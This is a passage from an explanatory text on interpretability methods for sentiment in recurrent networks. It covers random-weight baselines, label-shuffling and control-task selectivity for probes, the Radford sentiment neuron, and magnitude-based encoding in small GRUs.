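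The likely explanation is that an untrained network still gives each word its own fairly consistent vector, so the average vector over a review roughly records which words the review contains. A linear probe can then learn that "awful" counts against a film, acting as a bag-of-words classifier with almost no contribution from the network.

A trained network can pass this kind of test. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, they did better on the middle layers of the trained BERT than on the untrained copies.

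Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned list. They tested Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A separate language model described each feature, then used the description to judge where the feature was active. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for networks with random weights as for trained ones. In a control that gave each word new random noise at every occurrence, the descriptions did little better than chance.

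Another measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in the trained networks, but mostly kept responding to one word or a few in the random ones. So an untrained network can supply features for single words, but more abstract features require training.

A sensible score for "awful" is probably weak evidence about what a recurrent network has learned, because a random network with a trained final layer could produce one too. Opposite effects of "not" on "good" and "bad" are better evidence, but they still need to be compared with the effects in such a random network. The gates of a random GRU already respond to earlier words, so "not" arbitrarily changes the effect of "good", and a trained readout vector can pick out directions in which that change happens to be useful.

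A completely untrained network is too easy a baseline here. Its readout vector $w$ is random, so its polarity scores would agree with people only by luck. A fairer one keeps the recurrent weights random and trains only $w$ on the reviews. One would build $B$ such networks, starting from the same word vectors as the real one, and compute the same statistic for each, such as the opposing part of the change that "not" makes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the p-value as

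$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that do at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small experiment can give a significant result. Neither Sun and Lu nor Jin and colleagues include random networks in their comparisons.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Shuffling labels tests a different explanation. One way is to train the whole network on reviews with randomly assigned labels, which keeps the general effects of training but removes the sentiment information from the labels. Another is to leave the network unchanged and shuffle the human ratings among the phrases before computing the correlation.

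If a control shuffles ratings across all phrases, almost any method will score better on the real ratings than on the shuffled ones, because it only has to rank "awful" below "superb". A stricter control shuffles ratings only among phrases with the same adjective, such as "good", "very good" and "not good". A method then scores better on the real ratings only if it captures how the modifiers change the sentiment.

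*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of restricted shuffle. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will recover the answer to a task. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes were still more likely to rank a successful state above a failed one. The probability was higher by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, which are large differences.

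A fitted axis or probe can also memorize. To measure how much, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a probe to predict these labels. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can only learn them word by word. They define the probe's selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

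They tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The accuracies on the real task are nearly identical, but the large nonlinear probe could learn almost any labels. Judging by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which part of a network looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that it makes the word easier to identify.

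Memorization is even easier with n-gram vectors. A linear classifier with 300 inputs can separate up to 301 points in any way, unless the points are in a special arrangement. Sun and Lu's test has only 120 adjectives, so an axis fitted to their 300-entry vectors could separate the positive ones from the negative ones perfectly, even if the labels were random. A word's first-order vector is the same in every text, so testing the axis on new sentences with these adjectives wouldn't expose the problem. The test has to use words that were left out of the fitting.

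High accuracy on a control task may come from the network's vectors and not from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that gives a language model a prompt instead of training a classifier on its vectors. The probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a network's vectors can't contain random labels. If a vector identifies the word, it also determines any label assigned to that word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that low selectivity means only that one can't tell what the probe has used.

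The problem is worse for sentiment than for grammar. "Run" can be a noun or a verb, so a part-of-speech probe has to use the context. But "awful" is nearly always negative, so a sentiment probe can do most of its task by looking up each word, which is the same skill the control task rewards.

None of this affects ordinary polarity scores much, because the readout vector isn't fitted to the phrases being scored unless the network was trained on phrases. This is a good reason to prefer the readout vector to a fitted axis.

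### The sentiment neuron

A network's state can also contain sentiment that has no effect on its output. The best-known case for studying this is a single entry in a language model's state. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 entries in its state to predict the next character in more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, using no sentiment labels. They then trained a simple sentiment classifier on the network's final state and found that one entry was by far the most useful.

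A threshold on this entry alone classified 92.30% of IMDB test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 entries, a difference of 145 reviews out of 25,000. Radford and colleagues concluded that this entry, which became known as the sentiment neuron, contained almost all the sentiment information in the network.

A readable sentiment score in one entry does not show that the other entries lack the same information, because they might contain it in a less convenient form. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) found that they do. Removing the sentiment neuron from the classifier's input made little difference and sometimes improved the results. A classifier that used 100 randomly chosen entries did better than the sentiment neuron alone.

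Together, 100 ordinary entries could predict sentiment as well as one special entry. If each entry alone is correct 56% of the time, with independent, normally distributed errors, the sum of all 100 is correct 93% of the time. Real entries share some errors, so each would have to be more accurate than this, but none would need to look like a sentiment neuron. Radford and colleagues' classifier also had a penalty that favors using few entries, which tends to select the best one and hide the rest.

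The sentiment neuron still matters to the language model. Donnelly and Roegiest changed the input to a classifier, not the language model. When Radford and colleagues fixed the neuron at +1 or −1 while the model generated text, the reviews became mostly positive or negative, which shows that the model uses the neuron to choose its words. The control wasn't perfect, since one of the samples with the neuron set to −1 begins "Great little item". No comparable evidence exists for the 100 random entries, so the model may or may not use the sentiment that a classifier can find in them.

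*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has a small example of why removing an entry and setting its value can give such different results. Two entries, A and B, each copy the same input, and the output is on if either is on. Switching off A alone changes nothing because B still copies the input, and the same is true of switching off B alone. Someone who only removes entries one at a time would conclude that neither matters. But forcing A on when the input is off turns the output on, which shows that the network uses A.

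If subtracting the vector for "not good" in the middle of a review doesn't change the prediction, that is only weak evidence against the phrase score, because the network may have stored the phrase in more than one way. This is another reason to swap phrases instead of removing them.

The sentiment neuron also has a problem with long texts. Donnelly and Roegiest used adversarial examples and found that the network's final state is especially sensitive to the end of the text. Radford and colleagues had suspected this because their model did relatively worse on whole documents than on single sentences. Since reviewers often end with their conclusion, a score that reflects the sentiment of the last few sentences can look like a verdict on the whole review.

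### Magnitudes instead of directions

Polarity scores rely on sentiment lying along a direction, so that one fixed set of weights can read it. Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs to repeat lists of symbols, and the smallest ones distinguished positions by magnitude instead of direction.

Suppose, for example, that a network stores two digits in one number, as the first plus a tenth of the second. "3, 7" becomes 3.7 and "7, 3" becomes 7.3. The second digit is stored, but multiplying the number by a fixed weight won't recover it. One has to read the first digit and subtract it. The GRUs do something similar when they repeat the list. They output the symbol with the largest magnitude, receive it back as input, and remove it from the state, so the next symbol becomes the largest.

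Csordás and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the GRUs' hidden states. Giving each of 30 symbols its own direction in each of nine positions takes 270 directions, and these states had only 64 entries. Neither a linear probe nor a nonlinear one could decode the whole list from the final state, although the GRUs repeated 97% of the lists perfectly. A probe's failure to decode information therefore does not prove that the information is missing.

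This probably matters little for the overall sentiment of a review. A classifier doesn't have to recover the words in order, and its final layer reads the state only once, with fixed weights, so it can't remove one phrase before reading the rest. A phrase stored at a tenth of its original size moves the logit a tenth as much. Published evidence also suggests that models represent sentiment as a direction. In the LSTM trained on Yelp, sentiment accumulates along a line aligned with the readout. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports that a single direction mostly captures sentiment in a range of attention-based models, and that intervening on it affects their output, including on SST.

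Csordás and colleagues say it is unclear whether networks use magnitudes in this way on more complex, real-world tasks. They found the pattern only in small networks, and it suits repeating a list in a fixed order. Sentiment networks with 168 or 300 entries are not large by comparison, but they don't have to remember every word.

Size may matter more for modifier words. In the invented network with a running total and a modifier entry, "not" sets the modifier entry to 1, which falls to 0.51 after three neutral words. A weaker negator that sets the entry to 0.51 would immediately put the network in the same state. The next "good" would then have the same effect right after the weak negator as it would after "not" and three neutral words.

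The Yelp GRU has two modifier directions, and a modifier's effect fades faster along one than the other. After three padding tokens, about 32% of the effect remains along the faster direction and about 50% along the slower one, so the GRU could use the ratio between them to track roughly how long ago the modifier came. A single score for "not" would not show this, even if it agreed closely with people's ratings.
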